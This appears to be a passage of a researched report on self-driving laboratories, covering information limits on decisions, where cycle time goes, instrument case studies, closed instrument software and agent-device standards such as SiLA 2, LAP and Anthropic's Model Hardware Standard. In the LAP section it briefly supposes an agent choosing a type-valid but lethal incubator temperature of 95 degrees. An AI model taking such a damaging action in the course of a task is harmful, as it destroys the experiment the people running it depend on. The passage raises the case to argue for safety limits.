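If the gap is too large, the laboratory estimates how much of it each extra measurement would close, and at what cost, delay and disturbance to the sample. Researchers can estimate the improvement from trial data by training one model on the present record and another on that record plus the new measurement, then comparing their errors on samples neither model has seen.

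In the paste example, perfect knowledge of the powder would cut the risk from 100 to 0, so the gap is 100. If the laboratory can tolerate a risk of 25, the 80 percent sensor is not good enough, because it closes only 36 percent of the gap and leaves a risk of 64. The 95 percent sensor closes 81 percent and leaves a risk of 19, which is acceptable. A laboratory that can't get the better sensor could slow the loop down and send each batch for a proper moisture test. It could also restrict the robot to powder that staff have dried in an oven, so the robot no longer needs to measure the moisture.

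The audit depends heavily on its trial data. If every trial batch were dry, the moisture sensor would appear worthless. If the test that stands in for perfect information also misses the moisture, the gap will appear to be zero. The audit also can't score a measurement that nobody thought to propose. This limitation is serious because unsuspected conditions are the most likely to be missing from the record.

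### A test on real materials

Most of Peng's demonstrations are calculations or simulations. The only one based on laboratory measurements uses public records from CAMEO, a closed-loop system that Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe in *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*. The records cover 278 samples of iron, gallium and palladium in different proportions. According to *Unsupervised Phase Mapping of X-ray Diffraction Data by Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2018), the samples come from a single silicon wafer, coated from three sources at once so that the mixture varies across it. Some iron-gallium alloys change shape strongly in a magnetic field, which is partly why materials scientists are interested in this family.

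Peng tested whether a model could better predict a sample's magnetic response from its composition when it was also given a summary of the sample's X-ray diffraction pattern, which reflects crystal structure. Adding the diffraction data lowered the prediction error on samples the model had not seen. The improvement held up against negative controls, and also when Peng held out whole blocks of samples instead of single ones. Peng calls the test exploratory and reports only the direction of the effect in the main text, not its size.

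This result could be expected because, as Kusne and colleagues explain, properties such as magnetism often peak within one crystal structure or at the boundary between two. A model that has only compositions must infer those boundaries from the magnetic readings.

The test may still not involve a missing measurement in the theorem's sense, because composition may largely determine crystal structure on a single wafer. If it does, a model with enough samples could learn the magnetic response from composition alone, and diffraction would barely lower the error floor. With only 278 samples, diffraction may help mainly by marking boundaries that the model has too little data to find. A sharper test would compare samples with the same composition but different heat treatments, because composition could not reveal the differences in their structure.

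Diffraction also takes time. Kusne and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per sample at a synchrotron, a large and heavily booked X-ray source, and more than ten minutes on an ordinary laboratory instrument. Measuring all 278 samples would therefore take a little over two hours at the synchrotron or about two days on the laboratory instrument.

### What better analysis can recover

Real software usually performs worse than the floor, so better analysis can often improve decisions without a new sensor. One of Peng's demonstrations is probably an example. A program had to pick a known molecule, such as paracetamol, from a list that also contained a fake made of two unconnected fragments with similar overall properties. Peng set up the original ranking to choose the fake in all 1,000 trials. After Peng added chemical checks, including whether the molecule was in one piece, the program ranked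 the right molecule first in 998 trials.

Standard chemistry software can compute most of these checks from the molecule's written formula, which the program already had, though Peng treats them as an extra record. By the theorem, a calculation on the existing record can't lower the floor. It can only bring a poor decision-maker closer to the floor, as seems to have happened here.

Before Kusne and colleagues used CAMEO to search for a better optical-memory material, they had measured how light reflected from 177 samples. Converting those spectra into the property they wanted took an expert hours, so at first CAMEO used the raw spectra. Because crystal structure affects how a material reflects light, neighbouring samples with similar spectra were more likely to share a structure. This gave CAMEO a rough map before it had taken any X-ray measurements. It found the best sample after 19 steps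 and about 10 hours, compared with more than 90 hours for measuring and processing all 177. CAMEO still used X-rays to check the structure of each sample it chose.

Computation can also be useful with no new data at all. Under the data processing inequality, a classical result, processing data cannot add information about its source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that results of this kind assume unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, computation can make previously inaccessible information usable. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Similarly, a simulation can work out consequences of known physics that nobody had calculated. It might show that dry powder needs 10 millilitres more water and damp powder 10 less, but it could not determine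 whether the powder in the robot's container is dry or damp.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a bolder case for analysis. Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that an observation carries no information about a quantity that is uncorrelated with it, but argues that the theoretical limit on what can be inferred from an observation is so far above human performance that it rarely matters.

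The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a webcam can't separate the gravitational pull between two apples from the push of a gentle breeze. When the apples are half a metre apart, the pull is billions of times weaker than the breeze. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from moving air. Each extra frame of the same apple also adds less information than the one before.

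Yudkowsky and titotal agree on the principle but disagree about how often the useful correlation is too weak to exploit. Suppose software can guess the powder's moisture correctly 60 percent of the time from a video of it being poured. By the powder formula, 96 percent of the risk would remain. If the software had about a hundred such clues with independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time, and only about 8 percent of the risk would remain. But a hundred frames of the same heap would not have independent errors, because they share the same lighting and lumps.

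Better analysis can replace a missing sensor if the existing data differ between situations that need different actions, and if that difference is large enough to detect through the noise. The software also needs a way to interpret the difference, based either on physics or on earlier examples in which someone measured the hidden quantity directly. That method must also work in the laboratory where the software is used, which is a recurring difficulty for programs that learn to interpret signals.

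Prior knowledge also lowers the risk, because it shows which possibilities are more likely before any measurement. If a supplier's history shows that 95 percent of batches are dry, the robot can add 9 millilitres every time and bring the risk down to 19 without a sensor. That figure is an average over all batches, and the rare damp batch still gets 9 millilitres more water when it needs 10 less. Prior knowledge can also make a system less accurate as new data come in. When Kusne and colleagues gave CAMEO a computed map of the likely crystal structures in the iron-gallium-palladium samples, its own map was better early in the run than it was without the computed map, but worse near the end.

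Software can also learn about a hidden condition by acting. The paste robot could add 1 millilitre and check whether the strength improves. The first mix would be off by 9 or 11 millilitres, for a risk of 101 instead of 100. If the strength test can detect this small change, the robot could correct every later mix from the same batch. This is consistent with the theorem, because the result of the first mix is part of the record for the second. Well-chosen experiments can therefore replace a sensor, as long as a wrong first step is tolerable and the hidden condition lasts.

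Peng tests the effect of time by simulating a particle on a spring. A hidden force pushes the particle and reverses at random, and software tries to cancel the force while observing only the particle's position. When the force reverses slowly, the software can infer its direction from the particle's drift and cancel much of it. When the force reverses quickly, its direction has often changed before the software can work it out. In that case, a separate force sensor lowers the risk, even if its readings are noisy and slightly late.

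## Is measurement really the slowest part?

Measurement is the slowest step in some automated laboratories, but in many others, preparing the sample or waiting for it to react or grow takes longer. People who call measurement the bottleneck often mean that it takes too long. The risk-floor theorem instead concerns what a record contains, and it would hold even if every reading arrived instantly.

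The claim that measurement is the bottleneck can mean three things. Measurement may take up most of each cycle, it may give too little information to choose the next experiment well, or it may need a person because no robot can do it. A faster instrument solves only the first problem. If measurements give too little information, the lab needs a different instrument, or needs to read the same one at a different moment. If the work needs a person, the lab needs new equipment or a new procedure.

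### A ten-hour cycle

Suppose one laboratory cycle takes ten hours: one to design the experiment, four to make the sample, four to measure it and one to analyse the data. If AI made design and analysis instant, the cycle would still take eight hours, so the laboratory would work only 1.25 times as fast.

More generally, if a fraction f of the cycle becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the speed-up is:

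S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies this formula to chip design, also with f = 0.2. AI that works 20 times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.235, and infinitely fast AI gives 1.25.

| Change to the ten-hour cycle | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instant design and analysis | 8 | 1.25 |
| Instant measurement | 6 | 1.67 |
| Instant sample preparation | 6 | 1.67 |
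| Instant design, analysis and measurement | 4 | 2.5 |

Faster AI also increases measurement's share of the cycle, from 40 percent to half of the eight hours that remain once design and analysis are instant.

Real laboratories overlap their work. A robot can make the second batch while an instrument measures the first, so this laboratory could start a batch every four hours instead of every ten. Neither instant AI nor instant measurement would raise that rate, because making a batch would still take four hours. But the software would have to design each batch before it has results from the previous two. With instant AI, only the previous batch's results would be missing.

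The formula also applies only if the number of cycles stays the same. If better choices reach the goal in 10 cycles instead of 20, the work takes half as long, on top of any time saved within each cycle. Halving the cycles and making design and analysis instant would cut 200 hours to 80. AI can therefore speed up the work by much more than 1.25 times, but only if each result carries enough information to improve the next choice.

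### Where the time goes

Few groups publish a full time budget, but Anker, Jensen and colleagues do in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025). Their ScatterLab, which made gold nanoparticles at a synchrotron in Sweden, took about 17 minutes per cycle: about nine to make the particles, three and a half to wash the equipment, two to run the algorithm, and two for X-ray measurements, one of the sample and one of a blank without gold. Instant measurement would have made the loop only about 13 percent faster, the same as an instant algorithm.

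Each reading was quick, but measurement still constrained ScatterLab because time at the synchrotron was scarce. Most automated laboratories that make gold nanoparticles track them by how they absorb light, which is cheap to measure. But particles of different shapes can have overlapping absorption spectra, and the spectra cannot show how the atoms are arranged. X-ray scattering can, but measuring it this quickly usually requires a synchrotron, and the team had the beam for four days. Starting from 24 random recipes, the software closely matched the scattering pattern of its target structure on the 41st experiment.

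Chemical analysis can take a larger share of the time. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) replayed an LC-MS campaign from Toronto, allowing 15 minutes of instrument time per injection. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes for a whole campaign.

Making many samples at once can turn a balanced laboratory into one that spends nearly all its time measuring. A wafer whose composition varies from place to place, like those CAMEO searched, provides many different samples in about the time it takes to make one. Most instruments then examine them one spot at a time. In *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints* (2026), Slautin and Kalinin give the time for a batch of M samples as:

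T = αT₁ + βMT₂

T₁ is the time to make one sample and T₂ the time to measure one. The factor α allows for a batch taking longer to make than a single sample, and β for the handling time saved when the samples share a wafer. If each step takes four hours, the batch takes no longer to make than one sample, and sharing a wafer saves no handling time, a batch of 15 takes 4 + 15 × 4, or 64 hours. That is 4.3 hours per sample instead of eight, but measurement now accounts for 94 percent of the time. Halving the measurement time would cut the total to 34 hours, while halving the time to make the batch would cut it only to 62.

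Researchers introduced such wafers in the 1960s, and Slautin and Kalinin write that slow characterisation and difficult data handling limited their use for decades. With batches, the software must also choose a whole line of compositions before it has any results. In simulations of three-element alloys, choosing one sample at a time worked better unless batching cut the time per sample to less than about 60 to 70 percent of the original. In the example above, batching cuts it to 53 percent.

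### The rival bottlenecks

Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Chemical Experiments*, call synthesis the bottleneck in materials design, because simulations cannot replace experiments on real materials. On their robotic platform for making laser dyes, each reaction that joins two building blocks runs for 16 hours, so a molecule that needs four of these reactions takes 64 hours of reaction time before anyone can measure the finished dye. Robots also have trouble with tasks that chemists find fairly easy, such as dispensing powders and separating liquids.

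Inorganic materials can take even longer. Berkeley Lab (2026) estimates that finding a working recipe for a new solid takes weeks to years of trial and error. This only partly supports the view that synthesis is the slowest step, because each trial includes a measurement as well as a reaction. If the measurement shows only that the reaction failed, the next recipe is partly a guess. A measurement that also showed why it failed could reduce the number of trials, even if each trial took just as long.

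Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, says the fundamental bottleneck in biotechnology is that scientists still run most of their experiments by hand. His comment appears in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* (2026), an announcement calling for new kinds of instruments. Ginkgo's own work with GPT-5 partly supports his view, since people still did much of the preparation by hand.

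Andy Hickl, chief technology officer of the Allen Institute, a research organisation, says in the same announcement that laboratories are trying to run AI on instruments designed for a person at a bench, and that this is "now the limiting factor". An instrument can be fast and informative but still useless to a closed loop if other software cannot control it or read its data. Hickl's complaint overlaps with the claim about measurement because some measurements are hard to automate.

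Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, considers making and testing together to be the bottleneck. Coley's *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) says that some molecules take months or years to synthesise and that even a successful reaction can give ambiguous results, citing A-Lab as an example. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab's researchers corrected a 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether its materials were new and whether the data supported its claims. A time budget would not show this problem, because the analysis had seemed complete when the software finished. Some such ambiguities need another measurement rather than better software.

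Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, takes a very different view. Beam told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments, and argues that most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected separate areas of the field. Beam may be right about these rare discoveries, but a connection between two areas still needs a test, and someone must have made the observations that suggest it. Most closed loops also have more modest aims, such as a cheaper recipe or a better catalyst.

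Kelly's company sells laboratory automation and Beam's develops reasoning models, so each has a commercial interest in the bottleneck they name. They may still be right, but neither gives figures for how much time each step takes.

### The comparison with mathematics

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in laboratory science, and one explanation is that computers can check mathematical results. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. The check needs no sample or instrument, and repeating it gives the same result. Michael Brenner, a researcher at Harvard and Google, says in the Renaissance Philanthropy announcement that automated research has made tremendous progress in coding and mathematical reasoning, and now has to extend to real experiments.

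Measurement is one of several stages in producing a laboratory result. King distinguishes the physical event, its measurement, the processed data and the scientific claim. An instrument can give a wrong reading for a reaction that worked, or software errors can lead to the wrong conclusion from an accurate reading.

This contrast fits the idea that measurement holds laboratory AI back but can't prove it, because the two fields differ in other ways. Mathematics requires no reagents or samples, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas using only computing time. Its methods are also mostly written down, unlike much of the skill of laboratory work. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Even with a proof checker, someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

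Laboratories that changed how they measure, or which samples they measure, provide more direct evidence.

### Reading a reaction while it runs

Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University makes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size partly determines the colour they glow. The ingredients flow through a heated tube less than a millimetre wide, and optical sensors measure the product. The time the liquid spends in the tube, called the residence time, affects how large the crystals grow.

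In the older method, the system sets the flow rates, waits for the output to settle and then takes a reading. According to NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), the system could sit idle for up to an hour per experiment. In the new method, the pumps slow down gradually, so each portion of liquid spends longer in the tube than the one before it. The sensors take a reading every half second, and a formula gives the residence time (the time spent in the tube) for each reading.

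The supplement to *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), by Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, reports that fifteen of these ramps took 360 minutes and used 67 millilitres of liquid. The researchers calculated that the older method would have needed 4,414 minutes and 1,046 millilitres to cover the same conditions, or 12.3 times as long and 15.6 times as much liquid.

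That comparison favours the new method because it assumes a separate experiment for every half-minute of residence time, usually from 1 to 8.5 minutes. The colour mostly changes smoothly over that range, so a laboratory using the older method might take only three readings, at 1, 4.5 and 8.5 minutes. If it still waited four residence times before each reading, the three would take 56 minutes. A ramp takes 24 minutes, so the new method would be 2.3 times as fast. AIChE's *Speeding Up "Self-Driving" Labs* (2025) also reports a smaller gain in exploration than in data, with ten times the data but exploration at least three times as fast.

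The ramps are also less accurate than the older method. In 21 comparisons, the typical error in the wavelength of the glow was 4.1 nanometres, whereas repeats of a single experiment by the older method varied by only about 1.2 nanometres.

The group trained a model on the ramp data, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose ten experiments for each of four target colours. These experiments used the older, settled method. The ramps gave the search a good start. Its first tries missed the target wavelengths by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometres, but later ones came within 1 nanometre of every target, according to the supplement. NC State's announcement, however, says the system identified the best candidates on its first try after training.

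The sensors were fast all along. The extra data came from recording during a wait that the older method had treated as dead time.

### Steering an X-ray beam

CAMEO saved time almost entirely by measuring fewer samples. In its search for an optical-memory material, all 177 compositions were already on one wafer, so sample preparation took no time within the loop. CAMEO found the best composition in 19 steps. Compared with processing every sample, the number of samples and the time both fell about ninefold.

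Each step took 20 to 25 minutes, far longer than the 30-second X-ray reading. An expert was converting each chosen sample's optical data at the same time, which Kusne and colleagues call an intensive task. This conversion probably took up most of each step. If so, a brighter X-ray source would barely have sped up the loop, but software that did the conversion might have sped it up considerably.

The X-rays still provided important information. CAMEO first used them to map which compositions shared a crystal structure. Once the map was 80 percent settled, it searched for the best material, using the boundaries between structures as a guide. The best material it found, an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, lay on one of those boundaries. Its optical bandgap, which determines what light it absorbs, differed by 0.76 electronvolts between its two memory states, compared with 0.23 for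 a well-known alloy of the same elements.

Kusne and colleagues also reran the search 100 times on the complete data and compared CAMEO with a standard optimiser that did not use crystal structure. At its largest, CAMEO's average lead was 20 steps, or about seven or eight hours at 20 to 25 minutes per step. CAMEO also had built-in rules about how crystal structures can coexist, so the diffraction data may account for only part of its lead.

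*Real-time Multi-instrument Autonomous Discovery of Novel Phase-change Memory Materials* (Lee, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes CAMEO's successor, which ran two instruments at once. The researchers coated two wafers with the same range of manganese, antimony and tellurium mixtures, then put one in an X-ray diffractometer and the other under an electrical probe. A shared model combined both sets of results and chose the next spot to measure on each wafer. The system mapped the crystal structures and found the composition with the highest resistance in 25 rounds, which took less than five hours, whereas scanning a full grid usually takes several days.

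The electrical probe finished first in each round and then sat idle until the diffractometer finished. Measurement was the slowest part of this loop, but only because the researchers had made every sample before the loop began.

### Watching inside a furnace

A-Lab's diffractometer examines a powder only after it leaves the furnace, so it does not show which intermediate compounds formed during the reaction. Scientific American reports that A-Lab is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen and let the laboratory adjust experiments mid-run.

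Suppose two recipes both produce a powder that is only half the intended material. In one, the ingredients formed an intermediate compound that was slow to react further. In the other, the intended material formed early and then broke down. The first recipe may need more heating and the second less, but the final diffraction patterns could look alike. A record of the whole reaction would distinguish the two cases, though it wouldn't shorten the heating.

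Scientists have made this kind of measurement before, outside a closed loop. *X-Ray Experiment confirms theoretical model for making new materials* (2018) describes an experiment at SLAC National Laboratory in which researchers put the ingredients in a thin glass tube and used X-rays to watch each compound form. In *A-Lab* (2026), Recatala Gomez describes using a heated diffractometer to study how different nickel and lithium ingredients react to form battery materials.

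Prediction could make some of these measurements unnecessary. A Berkeley Lab model can simulate in minutes the sequence of compounds that form when solids react. Its predictions agreed closely with decades of published experiments, but so far the researchers have trained it only on oxides of barium and titanium. Extending it to other materials will take more data on how quickly atoms move through them, and records from inside a furnace could help test its predictions.

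### A battery laboratory that air kept spoiling

Argonne National Laboratory planned a closed loop to find better solvents for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The charged molecules in these liquids gradually decay, and air destroys many of them. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried four ways of tracking the decay before it had a workable system.

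| Method | Pace | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons | 15 combinations in four months | One sample at a time, sealed by hand |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects hydrogen atoms in the decay products | 3 to 5 minutes per reading, about 10 samples at once | Overlapping signals that needed a person to interpret |
| Gas chromatography, which separates the products | 15 minutes per sample | Air leaking in through punctured seals |
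| Plate readers, which track fading colour | 768 samples a week | Air, solvents that attacked the plates, and condensation |

Electron paramagnetic resonance gave the most direct measurement, but the half-lives of the 15 combinations added up to about 3,110 hours, or 130 days, which is roughly the whole four months of instrument time. That time was therefore spent waiting for molecules to decay, and the most stable ones, which the researchers most wanted to find, occupied the instrument the longest.

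The nuclear magnetic resonance instrument had a robot that could load 120 tubes, but it could follow only about ten samples at once because fast reactions needed frequent readings. With gas chromatography, each reading punctured the vial's seal again, and surrounding the instrument with nitrogen reduced the leaks but did not stop them. The researchers then prepared fresh vials for each stage of the decay. Studying four systems this way took 500 injections over 50 days.

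Plate readers worked because the charged molecules are strongly coloured and fade as they decay. In the first trial, air came through the film over the wells and bleached the liquid from the top down, so the team moved the work into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen. Some solvents then dissolved the plastic plates, and others condensed on the film and distorted the readings. The team changed the plates, shook them between readings and corrected the data.

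The final system was faster but provided less information, which was a reasonable trade for a search through hundreds of solvents. Fading colour shows how quickly a molecule decays but not what it turns into. The slower methods could help identify those products.

Once measurement was fast enough, finding the chemicals and removing the air from them by hand limited the study's pace. The study needed about 150 chemicals, and the laboratory had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers. Machine learning found good solvents only two to three times as fast as a well-designed random search, and its advantage shrank as the untested options ran out. Robertson and colleagues say this is because changing a single atom can greatly alter how a molecule behaves.

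In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose a similar exchange for 3D-printed metals. A quick hardness test can stand in for a slower test of how much pulling force the metal withstands, but it can miss hidden pores that would make the metal break early. Their software would order the slower test whenever its prediction was too uncertain. They have not yet reported results.

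### Growth and destructive tests in biology

In many biology experiments, the slowest part is waiting for the cells. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) notes that many biological processes take a minimum time that automation cannot shorten, and that robots speed up research mainly by running many experiments in parallel and without breaks. At Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, for example, robots grow cells in 1,536-well plates and photograph them under microscopes. They can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American.

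Incubation can take up most of a biological loop, even one without living cells. Ginkgo's protein reactions usually incubated for 20 hours before the final reading. If that reading and the handling around it took an hour, making them instant would shorten the 21-hour process by only about 5 percent.

Biology often lacks information because many assays destroy the cells they measure. To measure the amino acids inside yeast with a mass spectrometer, a laboratory has to break the cells open. It can't measure the same cells again later, so it has to grow a separate culture for each time point. Ten time points with four replicates each need 40 wells per recipe instead of four, so a 96-well plate has room for two recipes instead of 24. Differences between wells can also look like changes over time.

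Optical density and microscopy can follow living cells in the same well, but they reveal much less about the chemistry inside. The 2026 Eve recorded a full growth curve for each culture but only one chemical reading, at the end of the 20 hours. If an amino acid had built up in the fifth hour and disappeared by the twentieth, that reading would not have shown it.

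## Why are laboratory instruments hard for AI to operate?

Manufacturers design most laboratory instruments for a person who opens a door, places a sample and clicks through a program on a nearby computer. Software that chooses experiments cannot do these things without extra engineering. A laboratory may therefore own the instrument it needs for a measurement but be unable to use it in a closed loop.

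### The obstacles on one microscope

A scanning electron microscope makes an image of a sample's surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. Many of these microscopes also identify the elements in the sample from the X-rays it gives off. To use one, a researcher fixes the sample to a holder, puts it in a chamber, closes the door and waits while pumps remove the air. The researcher then sets the voltage and magnification in the manufacturer's program, focuses the image by eye and saves it.

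The sample holder and door are easy to handle by hand. A robotic arm must locate the holder exactly, grip it without touching the sample, and detect whether the door has closed.

The manufacturer's program for controlling an instrument suits someone looking at a screen. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Owl·AuraID 1.0* that characterisation is harder to automate than synthesis partly because much of the skill lies in graphical software, undocumented procedures and operators' habits. For example, an experienced operator watches the X-ray signal build up, keeps collecting if it looks noisy and stops early once it is clear, whereas a command to collect for 60 seconds runs for the same time whatever the signal looks like.

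Other software can avoid the screen if the instrument has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs can send to it. Some instruments have no API, and others have a poorly documented one. Thermo Fisher's customers can pay millions for an electron microscope and then have to buy a licence for the API that automates it, according to *Antitrust & the Science Instrument Industry* (2025), an essay apparently by Charles Yang of Renaissance Philanthropy.

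Instrument data can be inaccessible to outside software. *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024) warns that manufacturers' tools may use proprietary file formats and may not give other software full control. According to *Antitrust & the Science Instrument Industry*, some manufacturers encrypt the data so that only their own programs can open it. An AI system could then start a measurement but not read the result. Pinkard and Norlin point out in *The missing data for intelligent scientific instruments* that most instruments also discard commands and metadata that AI systems could learn from.

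Researchers told Yang's 2025 workshop on autonomous instruments that they had spent 9 to 18 months writing their own drivers before their instruments could work together. One microscope setup at the Janelia Research Campus used seven manufacturers' programs with no shared interface.

### The call for autonomous instruments

That workshop led to *On the Need for Autonomous Science Instruments*, a call to action that Renaissance Philanthropy published in February 2026. More than 25 researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan backed it, with Yang as lead author. They point out that governments and investors committed nearly $2 billion to autonomous laboratories in 2025, and they ask instrument manufacturers for three things:

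- Open data and software control, so that a laboratory's own programs can run the instrument and read its results.
- Physical design for automation, so that robots can load and operate it.
- Modular parts, so that a laboratory can rearrange its equipment for a new experiment.

An instrument that meets only one of these demands may still need a person. For example, an instrument with an open API may have a door that is awkward for a robot to open, and one with a motorised door may save its data in encrypted files.

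How much modularity matters depends on the research. A laboratory that varies the ingredients of one product can keep the same equipment for months. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, argues that a largely fixed set-up is good enough for this kind of optimisation but restricts open-ended discovery. It also finds that laboratory hardware has advanced more slowly than the software that runs it.

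Renaissance Philanthropy is planning a fund to develop new instruments, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But many of the complaints come from people who have spent months getting equipment to work, and are specific enough for a laboratory to check before buying an instrument.

### Why manufacturers keep their systems closed

According to *Antitrust & the Science Instrument Industry*, manufacturers earn thin margins on the instruments themselves and more on consumables and complete systems. For example, a laboratory that owns an LC-MS machine has to keep buying columns for it. Danaher, one of the largest manufacturers, bought the mass spectrometer maker AB Sciex and Phenomenex, which sells columns and other supplies. A company with this business model gains from making it inconvenient to mix its products with a competitor's.

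The essay also cites consolidation as a cause. Thermo Fisher, Danaher, Agilent and Bruker have bought many smaller companies, which leaves customers with fewer alternatives if the software is bad. Size does have advantages, according to the essay, because an electron microscope needs specialist engineers to install and maintain it, and a company with many products can spread the cost of employing them.

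Consolidation is probably only part of the explanation, because a small manufacturer with thin margins would have the same reason to lock customers in. Yang doubts that antitrust action would be enough, since it often moves product lines between the same few companies. When Agilent bought Varian in 2010, for instance, American regulators made the two companies give up several mass spectrometry lines, which went to Bruker. Yang would prefer new companies that build instruments for automation from the start.

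Manufacturers may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to lock-in. A customer's program could drive a lens into a sample, and the manufacturer's engineers might then have to repair the damage under a service contract. Supporting an open interface also costs money for as long as customers rely on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), however, expects common designs to lower costs for both manufacturers and laboratories, because fewer engineers would have to solve the same integration problems.

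### Shared languages for devices

If every incubator accepted the same command for setting its temperature, a laboratory could replace one model with another without writing a new driver. SiLA 2, the instrument standard that ChemOS 2.0 uses, aims to make this possible. Each device presents a list of commands and readings, each with a defined data type. A temperature has to be a number, for example, so the device rejects the word "warm". OPC UA LADS does a similar job for laboratory and analytical devices. It extends OPC UA, a communication standard that factories use, so it helps companies connect their laboratories to their production lines.

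Neither standard creates access that a manufacturer has not provided. Someone still has to write a driver for each device, which is difficult if the device has no API.

*LAP* (2026), a proposal for a protocol between agents and instruments, argues that existing standards suit conventional programs, which follow fixed instructions, better than agents, which pursue a goal and may choose unexpected steps. Suppose an incubator that can reach 95 degrees Celsius holds living cells. A conventional program sets it to 37 degrees because a programmer who knew about the cells wrote that number. An agent might choose 95, which would kill the cells but would pass a check on data types because it is a valid number within the device's range.

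NIST's broader programme for materials laboratories, *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, covers sample management, instrument control, data, and the connection of algorithms and models. It includes sample management because two instruments that share a communication standard can still need differently shaped sample holders. NIST also set up a workshop for manufacturers and laboratories to draft a guide to designing instrument hardware and software for autonomous laboratories.

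### Agents that use the manufacturer's screen

An agent that can see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard doesn't need an API. Owl-AuraID, from Deng and colleagues in China and Hong Kong, operates instruments this way. It can also open files in proprietary formats with the manufacturer's program and export the data.

The agents needed training to do this. Deng and colleagues found that they were often unreliable on instrument software they had not seen before. Putting the manual in the agent's prompt was not enough, because a procedure can take dozens of actions, and a few difficult ones cause most of the failures. If any mistake ruins the run, an agent that gets each of 40 actions right 99 percent of the time will complete the procedure only 67 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per action, it will succeed 96 percent of the time.

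To solve this, the team had an expert demonstrate each procedure. The system records the mouse movements, keystrokes and changes on the screen, then turns them into a reusable skill. The agent can change the skill's settings, such as voltage and magnification. The skill also checks what is on the screen before continuing, whereas a simple recording would click on the same spot every time and fail if a window moved. It can also include an expert's rules of thumb, such as collecting X-rays for longer when the preview is noisy.

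Deng and colleagues demonstrate the system on instruments that include an electron microscope, an X-ray scanner that builds three-dimensional images, and two types of optical spectrometer. They use a robotic arm to load the samples. They report no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not whether a laboratory could leave it running overnight. It is also unclear how many categories of instrument the system covers, since they count ten in the abstract and five in the section on operating instruments.

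Deng and colleagues accept that an API, where one exists, may be more reliable than an agent that operates the instrument's screen. The case for such an agent is strongest when the instrument is old or closed and the laboratory cannot replace it. The agent would probably need maintenance, because a software update that rearranges a menu could require a new demonstration.

### The Model Hardware Standard

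On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting agents to physical devices. Forlini (2026) calls it the company's first venture into physical AI. MHS grew out of work with Janelia, and models from other companies can use it.

The specification centres on a standard driver. According to Anthropic, the driver reduces each device to simple read commands, such as getting a temperature, and write commands, such as setting one. It also announces the device on the network in a standard format so that agents and other devices can find it.

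The larger difference from older standards is a description written for the agent. Users add notes in ordinary language about details that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm, or they let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver combines these notes into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robotic arm's speed and angles as an example. For the incubator, a user could note that it holds living cells, and a limit could block any temperature above 40 degrees.

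An agent can send commands one at a time or write a program that runs many of them without the agent reasoning between steps. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, checking with a camera how the beam had moved, and repeating this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script responds faster than a language model could, and people can inspect it before it runs again.

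Anthropic says MHS cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Its early users report other gains:

- Carnegie Mellon University ran dilution experiments about three times as fast, with equipment spread across three computers that had incompatible interfaces.
- QuEra, a quantum computing company, had an agent develop a controller for lasers that must stay at a very precise frequency. When a laser loses that frequency, the controller restores it without help 99.3 percent of the time.
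- The biotechnology company Genentech connected a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader for a standard protein test.

These results come from Anthropic and its partners, and the projects differ too much for a general estimate of the time saved. In the Genentech trial, samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to help Claude recognise that the problem was a physical fault rather than a software bug.

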